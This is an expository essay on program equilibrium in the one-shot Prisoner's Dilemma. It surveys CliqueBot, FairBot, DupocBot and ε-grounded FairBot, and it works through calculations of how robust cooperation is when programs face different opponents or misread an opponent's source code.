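# Robustness to different opponents and robustness to misreading in program equilibrium

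## Program games and two meanings of robustness

In a program game, each player submits a computer program, which receives the text of the other player's program as input and then chooses an action. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mainly because cooperation can be stable when programs read each other, even where it would otherwise collapse. The first programs to achieve this cooperated only with exact copies of themselves. In much of the later work, researchers look for programs that cooperate with a wider range of opponents, and they call these programs robust.

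"Robust" could also mean that cooperation survives when a program receives a faulty copy of its opponent's text. To check whether a program that tolerates unfamiliar opponents also tolerates faulty copies of familiar ones, we need some definitions and a game with numerical payoffs.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Defecting changes neither payoff. In each cell the row player's payoff comes first.

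| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The "exchange game" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* has this structure. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each decides whether to keep the cap or give it away. If a cap is worth 1 to its owner and 3 to the other person, the gains and losses match those in the table.

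A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Both players end up with 0, although they could each have got 2 by cooperating. Some papers use other numbers for the game. For example, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) adds 1 to every payoff, which doesn't change how any strategies compare.

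### Submitting a program instead of an action

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the idea its current name. In his example, two programmers each send a program to a shared computer to decide whether to open some of their private disk space to public use. He starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs, which means a pair of programs where neither player gains by changing only their own.

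Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma fits in two lines:

```
if opponent_text == my_text: cooperate
else: defect
```

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies, and they trace it to earlier papers by Howard and McAfee. They also name the two simplest programs, CooperateBot and DefectBot, which ignore their input and always cooperate or always defect. CliqueBot needs access to its own source code to make the comparison. The rules can provide that code, or the programmer can write CliqueBot as a quine, a program that reproduces its own source code. Oesterheld notes that the results are the same either way.

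To see why two CliqueBots form an equilibrium, suppose the second player has submitted one. If the first player submits an exact copy, both programs detect that the texts match and cooperate, and the first player gets 2. If the first player submits anything else, the second player's CliqueBot defects. The first player then gets −1 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, so even the best deviation yields 2 less than submitting a copy.

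Mutual defection remains an equilibrium in the program game, since two DefectBots ignore whatever the other player might submit. But the program game also adds many other equilibria. Tennenholtz's second theorem shows that, in games with any number of players, a program equilibrium can achieve any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as he could get if all the others tried to minimize his payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 0. One player could therefore always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, for payoffs of 0.8 and 2.4, and the worse-off player still couldn't gain by switching programs. In all these added equilibria, the programs compare texts and punish a mismatch.

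### One extra space

The comparison is also the weak point. In an interview with Daniel Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld gave two examples of how little it takes. One author types an extra space. Or one author writes CliqueBot as above and the other puts the condition the other way round:

```
if opponent_text != my_text: defect
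else: cooperate
```

Any programmer would call these the same program, but the files differ, so each defects against the other and both players get 0 instead of 2, even though neither tried to cheat. CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with a stray space just as it defects against DefectBot.

The mismatched pair is not an equilibrium either, because each player could gain 2 by switching to the other's text. If both switch at once, the texts still differ, so the players need to agree on a text in advance. That is awkward if they write their programs separately, perhaps years apart. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine the second version coming from a different community of programmers. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, judged the exact-copy equilibrium unlikely to arise in practice.

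An obvious fix is to give CliqueBot a list of acceptable texts. Barasz and colleagues found this inelegant because someone outside the program has to do all the reasoning about what belongs on the list, and because CliqueBot would still defect against any text that nobody thought of.

### "Robust" as an intuitive notion

Barasz and colleagues use "robust cooperation" to mean cooperation that does not require the two programs to have identical source code. According to Cooper and colleagues, programs that work by running their opponents are relatively robust, in particular because they respond in the same way to any two opponents that act the same.

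The rule of treating programs alike if they act alike is sensible, but less precise than it looks. Filan pointed out in the interview that CliqueBot and its reordered twin do *not* act the same. When both are given the text of CliqueBot, the first cooperates and the second defects. The rule would thus let a program distinguish between the two programs it was supposed to treat alike. Oesterheld replied that a recursive definition in his work with Cooper and Conitzer partly addresses this problem.

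Oesterheld described "robust program equilibrium" as an intuitive notion that many people find compelling. Despite the title of his 2018 paper, he said, it is not a solution concept like Nash equilibrium or trembling-hand equilibrium, which refines Nash equilibrium to allow for small slips in play. A game theorist who stopped at the poster for the later paper found it strange that nobody had formalised the notion. Oesterheld said part of the difficulty is deciding which departures count as harmless. If an opponent cooperates 95% of the time, for example, it is not obvious how much to punish the missing 5%.

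So the literature has no agreed definition to borrow. The two that follow, names included, are working definitions and come from no published paper.

### Diversity robustness: the opponent varies

Suppose every program reads its opponent's text exactly. Let p(q) be the action program p takes after reading program q. *Diversity robustness* is a program's cooperation with cooperative programs that differ from it.

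CliqueBot is cooperative in one sense, because it cooperates with its copies. But a different program that cooperated with CliqueBot would get defection in return and a payoff of −1. To judge how cooperative a program p is, it is useful to look at the set of programs q, other than p itself, for which p(q) and q(p) are both cooperation. The larger and more varied this set is, the more cooperative p is.

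For CliqueBot the collection is empty. It is much larger for FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent's program on its own source and copies the result. CooperateBot also has a large collection, but only because it cooperates with every opponent, including DefectBot, which gets 3 while CooperateBot gets −1. Barasz and colleagues therefore ask that a program be unexploitable as well as robust, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

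### Observation robustness: the reading varies

We now keep the pair of programs fixed and allow them to misread each other. An *observation channel* is a rule K(s | q) that gives the probability that a program reads the text s when its opponent's program is q. For each q, these probabilities add up to 1. Exact reading is the special case K(q | q) = 1. If a faulty link adds an extra space to one in twenty files, then K(q | q) = 0.95, and the version of q with the extra space has probability 0.05. Reading is useless in the extreme case where the channel's output doesn't depend on q.

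*Observation robustness* means that cooperation and the incentive to cooperate persist when the text a program reads may differ from the opponent's real program.

Most work on program games holds fixed how programs read each other. For instance, *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces program texts with lists of numerical parameters but still gives each player full access to the other's list, and leaves "partial or noisy transparency" to future work. The closest published concept to the observation channel is the transparency map in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). In that model, a program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might have submitted, and this distribution depends on the program the opponent actually submitted.

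A program that is misled without notice is in a different situation from one that knows how uncertain it is. Suppose a program accepts only the clean text and reads over the link with the stray spaces. Under the observation channel, it reads one text, clean or spoiled, and has no sign that anything went wrong, so it cooperates 95% of the time. Under a transparency map, it would receive the statement "95% clean text, 5% spoiled text" every time. Duclaux and colleagues use a threshold to turn such statements into actions, so that the program cooperates if the belief assigns acceptable programs a probability of at least α. With α at 0.9 the program always cooperates, and with α at 0.96 it never does, so knowing its uncertainty can help or hurt it.

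Three more terms describe what a given channel does to a given program.

The *acceptance set* of a program is the set of all texts on which it cooperates when it reads them. CliqueBot's contains one text, its own. CooperateBot's contains every text and DefectBot's contains none. (A program that flips coins, such as ε-grounded FairBot, has a probability of cooperating for each text instead of a plain yes or no.)

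A *false alarm* occurs when a program reads a cooperative opponent as one that does not deserve cooperation; its rate is η. Suppose two CliqueBots meet, and the first reads a stray space that isn't in the second's code, while the second reads the first correctly. The first defects and gets 3, and the second cooperates and gets −1. In the earlier case, the other author had typed the space, so the opponent was a different program. It defected too, and both players got 0. CliqueBot reads the same characters in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

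A *false match* is the opposite error, in which a program mistakes a defecting opponent for one that deserves cooperation. Its rate is φ. Suppose programs look each other up in a public register, and a player replaces his CliqueBot with DefectBot without updating the register. The opposing CliqueBot finds its own text listed for its opponent, cooperates, and gets −1. If the register is out of date in this way for one in ten defecting opponents, φ is 0.1.

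Both rates depend on the program and the channel together. The link with the stray spaces gives CliqueBot an η of 0.05 and CooperateBot an η of 0, because the corrupted text is still in CooperateBot's acceptance set. A misreading does no harm, even if every line is wrong, as long as the text stays on the same side of the acceptance set's boundary. That boundary also determines which unfamiliar opponents a program cooperates with under exact reading, which is the reason to suspect that the two kinds of robustness are related.

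### How often, and whether it still pays

Observation robustness covers two separate questions. One is how often the programs still cooperate when the channel makes mistakes. The other is whether submitting them is still an equilibrium when both players know about the mistakes.

CooperateBot and DefectBot show how much the answers can differ. Two CooperateBots always cooperate under any channel, since neither uses what it reads. They are never an equilibrium, because either player can switch to DefectBot and get 3 instead of 2. Two DefectBots never cooperate, but they are an equilibrium under any channel; Duclaux and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for every transparency map. A high rate of cooperation in a noisy test is therefore not evidence that players would keep submitting the programs that produced it.

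Only average payoffs matter for the equilibrium question. A player's average payoff is 3 times the probability that the opponent's program cooperates, minus the probability that his own does. Because the payoffs add up this way, whether the two programs tend to misread on the same occasions doesn't affect the averages, although it does affect how often both cooperate at once. A player whose program always cooperates gains 1 by switching to DefectBot. But the switch also changes what the opposing program is likely to read, and he loses 3 times any resulting fall in its probability of cooperating. With exact reading, CliqueBot makes that fall as large as possible, from 1 to 0. False alarms lower the starting probability and false matches raise the final one, so both kinds of error shrink the penalty for defecting.

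## Theorems on cooperation between programs that are not identical

### The folk theorem for exact copies

McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004) each invented CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues quote Binmore's related suggestion from 1987 that a game between computing machines might begin with the machines exchanging the numbers that encode their programs. Binmore dismissed cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. Howard discussed an argument that it is rational: two rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, as two good students reach the same answer to a sum, so each should choose as if choosing for both. Two copies of one program meet the argument's premise, since they will reach the same decision in the same position.

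Tennenholtz's theorem about the payoffs that such programs can achieve is a folk theorem, the usual name for a theorem that describes all the payoffs players can get in equilibrium. Rubinstein proved one too. As Cooper and colleagues state Tennenholtz's version, it also holds in the other direction, so no program equilibrium gives payoffs outside the range he described. "Feasible" here means that the players can produce the payoffs by randomising independently over their actions. The minimum for each player i is called his minimax payoff:

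```
min over the others' strategies of ( max over i's actions of i's payoff )
```

The proof that all these payoffs are reachable has the players agree on a target and write the whole plan into one text. If all the submitted texts match, each program plays its part in the target. If one player's text differs, the other programs play the combination of strategies that holds him down to his minimax payoff. The target gives every player at least that much, so no player gains by submitting a different text.

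In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose one program cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q. Their payoffs are 3q − p and 3p − q respectively, and neither may fall below 0. The theorem therefore allows every pair of probabilities in which neither program cooperates more than three times as often as the other. It rules out one program always cooperating while the other always defects, because the cooperating program's player gets −1 and would do better with DefectBot.

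It is harder to achieve all these outcomes with programs that tolerate differences in the text. Oesterheld remarked in his 2022 note that no such program known at the time was enough to prove Tennenholtz's theorem for every number of players.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A natural fix is to base the decision on what the opponent does instead of how its source code is written. The simplest such program passes its own source code to the opponent as input, runs the opponent, and copies the resulting action. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but the program never produces an action against a copy of itself, because each run starts another run and has to wait for it to finish.

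FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues published from an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, looks for a proof instead:

```
if Peano Arithmetic proves "opponent cooperates with me": cooperate
else: defect
```

Peano Arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so one can also use these axioms to prove statements about what programs do.

FairBot easily finds a proof that CooperateBot cooperates with it, so it cooperates too. Assuming that Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, there is no such proof for DefectBot, and FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An opponent therefore gets 2 if FairBot cooperates, since the opponent must be cooperating as well, and at most 0 if FairBot defects. So if two FairBots cooperate with each other, neither player can gain by switching to another program.

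It is not obvious that they cooperate, because each seems to be stuck until the other moves, as in the endless simulation. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer. He says he also got it wrong at first.

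The answer comes from a theorem that Löb published in 1955. Write □A for "Peano Arithmetic proves A". Löb's theorem is then:

```
If Peano Arithmetic proves (□A → A), then Peano Arithmetic proves A.
```

The statement □A → A says that if A has a proof, then A is true. Although it looks harmless, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove it for every A. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an open conjecture. If Peano Arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof, it is true", then by Löb's theorem it could prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

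The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves □A → A. A standard construction gives a sentence S equivalent to "if S has a proof, then A".

1. Suppose S has a proof. Then "if S has a proof, then A" has one too, because it is the same statement.
2. Peano Arithmetic can check the proof of S, so it can also prove that S has a proof.
3. Putting these together gives a proof of A. Since □A → A, it follows that A.
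4. Peano Arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves "if S has a proof, then A". But that is S, so S has a proof.
5. Peano Arithmetic can check this proof as well, and so it proves A.

Suppose a FairBot meets its own copy, and let A be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". It follows directly from the code that if A has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. This implication is □A → A, so by Löb's theorem A has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

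Barasz and colleagues also give a version of the argument for two FairBots with different source code. This version matters more for diversity robustness. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. From the two programs' code, □B → A and □A → B.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each.
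4. Therefore □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

This argument doesn't require the FairBots to have the same text, so they can be written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs in different logical systems, as long as some common system can carry out the five steps and both FairBots' systems prove everything it proves.

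The outcome depends on which action the program tries to prove its opponent will take. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld pointed out that the argument does not depend on cooperation being good for the players. If the program instead defects when it finds a proof that the opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise, the same five steps show that two copies defect.

### How wide FairBot's circle is

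Barasz and colleagues study modal agents, which are programs whose actions depend only on what is provable about how the opponent acts towards them and towards certain simpler programs. They prove that a modal agent treats two opponents alike whenever Peano Arithmetic proves that those opponents respond alike to every program. FairBot is a modal agent, but CliqueBot isn't.

FairBot still fails to cooperate with some programs. It doesn't cooperate with CliqueBot, because CliqueBot defects against it. Barasz and colleagues also describe a series of slower FairBots, each needing stronger assumptions about the consistency of arithmetic before it cooperates. They report, without including the proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with members far enough along the series.

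The greater concern in the paper is that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, getting 2 when it could have got 3. PrudentBot, the proposed alternative, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot passes, but the proof needs the extra axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If it were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with DefectBot. With the extra axiom available for the second test, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot.

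A program needs the test against a third program to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Suppose a program's action depends only on what is provable about the opponent's action towards it. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, as CooperateBot does. The program therefore cannot distinguish the two and must cooperate with both.

### Limiting the length of the proof

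FairBot as defined above can't run on a computer, because no procedure decides in general whether a statement has a proof. Critch solved this by limiting the search to proofs of at most k characters. The resulting program is now usually called DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of opponent cooperation". The journal version of Critch's result appeared in 2019.

A DupocBot with a very small k defects against everyone, because no useful proof fits within the limit. As k grows, the short proof about CooperateBot comes within reach first. Two DupocBots need a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let A(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. Critch's theorem says:

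```
If the system proves, for all k:  (A(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters) → A(k),
then for some threshold K it proves:  A(k) for all k > K.
```

The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough because every step in the proof of Löb's theorem takes up characters, including the steps that check an earlier proof. Most of the argument is the same for every k, but it has to include the number k itself, which takes only about log k symbols in binary. The length of the argument therefore grows roughly with log k, plus the characters needed to express the checking of a proof inside the system. Critch expects that in a practical theorem prover, this checking would take a number of characters proportional to the length of the proof being checked. A search limit that grows in proportion to k then eventually leaves plenty of room.

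To apply this to DupocBot, let A(k) be "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". DupocBot's code makes it cooperate if its search finds a proof of A(k) within the limit, so by the theorem it cooperates with its copy for every large enough k.

Critch extends the result to programs that differ in both code and search limit. Longer opponents need longer proofs, so each program's search limit is k plus an allowance that depends on the length of the opponent's text. Critch calls a program fair if finding a proof of the opponent's cooperation within this limit is enough to make it cooperate. If the allowance grows fast enough, then for any two fair programs there is a threshold r such that they cooperate whenever both their values of k are above r, even if those values differ. The theorem doesn't calculate the threshold, which can depend on the pair, so it doesn't give a programmer one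 value of k that works against every fair opponent.

Cooper and colleagues raise a more practical objection. If an opponent is hard to analyse, for instance because it is a large neural network, there may be no short proof of what it will do. Running such a program is often much easier than proving things about it.

### ε-grounded FairBot

In his 2018 paper, Oesterheld returned to the idea of running the opponent and added a coin flip:

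```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the opponent on my source code and copy its action
```

When two of these programs meet, each run ends immediately with probability ε and otherwise starts a simulation of the other program. The probability that this chain reaches n simulations is (1 − ε)^n, which goes to 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.05, the average is 19, and the chain reaches 100 simulations about 0.6% of the time.

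The innermost run ends by cooperating. Each enclosing run copies the action of the run inside it, so the outermost program also cooperates. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore cooperate with probability 1, no matter how small ε is. Only one of them needs the coin flip, because one program that eventually stops is enough to end the chain.

Against DefectBot, every simulation returns defection, so ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε. On average, DefectBot gets 3ε and ε-grounded FairBot gets −ε. Unlike FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot can be exploited, but its average loss is only 0.05 when ε = 0.05.

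Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The coin flip corresponds to the first round, and the simulation to the previous round. Like the program, tit for tat is slightly exploitable, since it loses the first round against an opponent who always defects.

Filan thought the method wasteful because a smaller ε makes the chain longer without changing the result, whereas a FairBot needs only one proof to cooperate with its copy. Oesterheld agreed, and suggested that a compiler could detect the pattern and either draw the chain's length at random or, since the result is always cooperation, skip the chain altogether.

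### When it pays to cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot

Let b be the benefit a player gets when the opponent cooperates and c the cost of cooperating, so that b = 3 and c = 1 in this game. Suppose one player submits ε-grounded FairBot and the other submits a program that cooperates with it with probability x. The simulated opponent has the same code and the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability x. ε-grounded FairBot therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and the other player's average payoff is:

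```
b(ε + (1 − ε)x) − cx  =  bε + x((1 − ε)b − c)
```

If the term in the last brackets is positive, the payoff rises with x and the best choice is to cooperate always. If it is zero, every x is equally good. Full cooperation is thus a best reply exactly when

```
(1 − ε)b ≥ c
```

With b = 3 and c = 1, this gives ε ≤ 2/3, which is the bound in Oesterheld's note. With ε = 0.05, always cooperating yields 2 and always defecting yields 0.15. With ε = 2/3, both yield 2. Above 2/3, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates unconditionally so often that defecting yields more. Two ε-grounded FairBots can use different values of ε, as long as neither exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above 0.

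The payoff depends only on x, so any program that always cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot does equally well against it. For example, a player who switches to CooperateBot still gets 2. A strict equilibrium requires every other program to do worse, so this one is not strict. CliqueBot's equilibrium is strict because any other text gets at most 0 against it. The lack of strictness is a drawback of diversity robustness, since a program that cooperates with many different opponents gives all of them the payoff from mutual cooperation.

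A player who switches from ε-grounded FairBot to CooperateBot still gets 2, but the other player can then switch to DefectBot and get 3. PrudentBot removes this problem, because CooperateBot gets −1 against it. The equilibrium in which both players submit PrudentBot still isn't strict, since a player can switch to FairBot and keep the payoff of 2.

Researchers disagree about how bad it is to cooperate with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues consider it a serious flaw, because much of the world behaves like a CooperateBot without being an agent. In their deliberately silly example, a person with a cold is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but no one would cooperate in return by infecting friends.

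Oesterheld was less sure, at least when another strategic player wrote the opposing program. That player might be choosing at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot, where each later program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. Compared with cooperating, defecting against CooperateBot gains 1 if the opponent is CooperateBot and loses 3 if it is the second program. In this game, cooperating with CooperateBot is therefore worthwhile if the second program is at least a third as likely as the first.

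### Proof-based and simulation-based programs together

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. If each cooperated only with programs of its own kind, the two approaches would have replaced many incompatible groups of programs with two larger ones.

Let A be "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If A has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, either because of the coin flip or because it copies FairBot. Together these give □A → A, so A is provable by Löb's theorem. Peano Arithmetic has no built-in notion of randomness, so the note treats the random program as an ordinary program that takes an infinite string of random bits as an extra input. The proof then considers separately the strings that lead to immediate cooperation and those that lead to a simulation.

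The note also covers a program by Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. When the opponent is a copy, the proof is trivial because both halves of the implication are the same statement. The program also cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot, because that opponent's code guarantees cooperation with any program that cooperates with it.

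PrudentBot is the exception, because its original form requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld relaxed the test so that the opponent only has to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. With ε = 0.1, a PrudentBot that requires 90% defection cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot. If it requires 95%, it defects, and ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates only 10% of the time. A test meant to exclude programs that cooperate even with defectors can therefore also exclude an opponent that would have cooperated fully.

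If ε is above 0 and at most 2/3, and θ is at most 1 − ε, any two of the four programs cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. CliqueBot doesn't reach mutual cooperation with any of them. The cooperation among the four is good evidence of diversity robustness, since they work in quite different ways. But they all come from one small research literature, and a stranger's program might reward or punish features that none of them takes into account.

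### Generalising the simulation method

Oesterheld's 2018 paper also turns other strategies for repeated games into programs. A rule π determines what to do given the opponent's last action. An ε-grounded πBot makes an opening move with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and applies π to the result. ε-grounded FairBot is the special case where the opening move is cooperation and π copies the opponent's action.

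With three players, this method may never finish if every program simulates both opponents, because each simulation can start two more. Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the probability of finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 11% for ε = 0.1. Simulating one opponent chosen at random avoids this problem, and it can sustain cooperation in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma if ε is at most 1/3. It fails in games where the punisher has to know who defected first, because a simulated player who defects may be punishing someone else.

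The solution fixes the depth of the simulations in advance. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is 0, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, itself included, with numbers removed from the front of the list so that the simulated programs get a smaller count. The simulations play out the earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game, and the program responds to the whole history. Many simulations are duplicates, and the expected running time is infinite for small ε unless the program stores and reuses results.

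With a shared list of random numbers, these programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than his minimax payoff, including payoffs that require the players to coordinate their randomness. This covers nearly all the payoffs that the exact-copy method can achieve.

When each program has only its own private random numbers, some outcomes are out of reach. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player has 3 dollars:

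| | Second player fair | Second player greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **First player keeps the money** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **First player sends the money** | 4, 2 | 0, 6 |

Suppose the first player's program simulates the second player's program once and sends the money only if the simulated player is fair. If the second player is always fair, he gets 2. If he is greedy at random a quarter of the time, he receives the money 75% of the time and averages 3 when he does, so his expected payoff is 2.25. A single simulation doesn't deter him, because he can be fair in the simulation and greedy in the actual game. Two independent simulations would lower his expected payoff to about 1.69 and deter him.

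Without shared randomness, the general ε-grounded πBot is not guaranteed to get two independent samples of its opponent's behavior. It simulates many earlier rounds, but the opponent's program can choose whether to play greedily based on a random number that is the same in all of those simulations, so either all of them show greedy play or none do. A simpler pair of programs does sustain the fair outcome. The second player's program always plays fairly, and the first player's program simulates it twice with separate random numbers. No chain of simulations can form because the second program never simulates anything.

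Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based program is good enough for some other games. In one, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate, and punishing a defector effectively requires two pirates to act together. Since the pirates can't coordinate their randomness, they punish together too rarely. With the general ε-grounded πBots, a pirate who defects three quarters of the time can average at least 10.66 gold pieces. The folk theorem therefore fails for simulation-based programs without shared randomness.

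These limits do not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two players' actions. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games of this kind, even with private randomness.

The negative results rely on a recursive definition of "simulation-based". A program qualifies if it uses its opponents' texts only by running them, and runs them only against the submitted programs or other simulation-based programs. CliqueBot doesn't qualify, because it inspects the text directly. A program that runs its opponent against CliqueBot doesn't qualify either, because it could use CliqueBot to tell CliqueBot from its reordered twin, even though neither of those two programs simulates anything.

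### Where the proofs rely on exact reading

All these theorems assume that each program receives its opponent's actual source code. Barasz and colleagues call "the perfectly reliable exchange of source code" the most prominent artificial feature of their set-up, ahead of the enormous computations. Each proof uses this assumption at a different step.

The proofs for CliqueBot and the folk theorem assume that programs read each other's text without error. They treat the result of comparing the opponent's text with the agreed text as certain evidence of whether the opponent submitted the agreed text.

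FairBot relies on both programs reading each other's text exactly. If the text FairBot reads is not the opponent's real program, a proof that this text cooperates shows nothing about the opponent. FairBot also tries to prove what the opponent does *on reading FairBot's true text*, so an opponent that receives a faulty copy may defect even though FairBot's proof is correct. The argument for two FairBots uses both assumptions in its first step, □B → A and □A → B, where the statement that one program tries to prove must be the same as the statement about what the other actually does. The argument for DupocBot uses the same step, and the length of the text DupocBot reads also sets its search limit.

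FairBot's proof search gives the same result even if FairBot misreads its opponent's source code, as long as the text it reads provably responds to FairBot in the same way as the real program. CliqueBot, by contrast, needs every character of the text to be correct.

For ε-grounded FairBot, exact reading is what allows the same x to appear twice in the payoff formula. One x is the probability that the real opponent cooperates, which determines what he pays. The other is the probability that the simulated opponent cooperates, which determines what he gets back. If ε-grounded FairBot runs a different text, that text has its own probability of cooperating, say y, and the real opponent's average payoff becomes

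```
b(ε + (1 − ε)y) − cx
```

The condition (1 − ε)b ≥ c assumes that y falls by as much as x when a player cooperates less. If y doesn't respond to x at all, cooperating only lowers the player's payoff by c, however small ε is.

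## Calculations of what happens when a program misreads its opponent

The following calculations show how much misreadings reduce cooperation and when players would stop submitting the programs. They are not taken from any published paper, though some start from published definitions and theorems.

All the calculations use the game with b = 3 and c = 1. Each program knows its own source code exactly and reads the opponent's text once. The players know the error rates, but a program gets no sign that a particular text is wrong. The two programs' errors are independent. The players are Rose and Bill, as in the exchange game.

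### Errors that don't change what the text does

Suppose the link adds a stray space to one file in twenty. Two CliqueBots then each cooperate 95% of the time. Both cooperate in about 90% of games, exactly one defects in 9.5%, and both defect in the remaining 0.25%. Rose and Bill each get an average payoff of 1.9.

The spaces make no difference to two ε-grounded FairBots. Each runs whatever text it receives, and a program with an extra space between two words runs as it did before. Both cooperate with probability 1, and each player gets 2. Diversity robustness carries over to misreading here because ε-grounded FairBot would cooperate with the version containing the extra space if someone had submitted it, so it also cooperates when the link adds the space.

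Renaming a variable throughout the file is just as harmless. Renaming it in only one place may crash the program, and then the outcome depends on the rules. Oesterheld assumes in his 2022 note that a program that never halts plays some default action, such as defection. If the rules also treat a crash as defection, a typing error can make any program behave like DefectBot.

Some changes to numbers are harmless too. If ε-grounded FairBot reads its twin's ε as 0.95 instead of 0.05, the simulated twin usually cooperates immediately instead of starting another simulation, so the result is the same.

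FairBot also ignores stray spaces. DupocBot is a little less safe because it limits proof length. In the formal system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence must identify the opponent's program. If a faulty link adds thousands of random characters as a comment, the sentence alone could exceed a fixed limit, and DupocBot would defect against a program that runs exactly as before. Critch's version reduces this problem by raising the limit for longer texts.

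In his interview with Oesterheld, Filan suggested a hybrid that cooperates immediately if the opponent's text equals its own and otherwise runs the ε-grounded routine. He doubted that the shortcut would help much, because other people's programs contain different spaces. But it works well for two copies that communicate over a slightly faulty link. With ε = 0.05, two hybrids always cooperate and simulate only for the 5% of texts with a stray space, which cuts the average number of simulations per program from 19 to about 1.

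### Errors of one symbol

A cooperator and a defector can differ by a single symbol. In a language where C and D denote the actions, CooperateBot could be the program C and DefectBot the program D. An ε-grounded FairBot that misreads C as D cooperates with probability 0.05 instead of 1.

The effect is less obvious when the error is in the text of another ε-grounded FairBot. Suppose Rose's program reads Bill's correctly except for one action:

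```
with probability ε: defect
otherwise: run the opponent on my source code and copy its action
```

Let x be the probability that Rose's program cooperates after reading this text, and y the probability that the altered program cooperates in the simulation. Then

```
x = ε + (1 − ε)y
y = (1 − ε)x
```

Substituting for y gives x = ε + (1 − ε)²x, and therefore

```
x = ε / (1 − (1 − ε)²) = 1 / (2 − ε)
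```

With ε = 0.05, x is about 0.51. The two programs take turns simulating each other until one stops. The result is cooperation if Rose's program stops the chain and defection if the altered program does. Rose's program has the first chance to stop, so cooperation is slightly more likely than defection. A smaller ε makes the chain longer and brings x closer to one half.

Bill's real program is unchanged. If it reads Rose's program correctly, it cooperates with probability 1, and Rose averages 2.49 while Bill averages 0.54. If both programs make the same error, each player averages 1.03.

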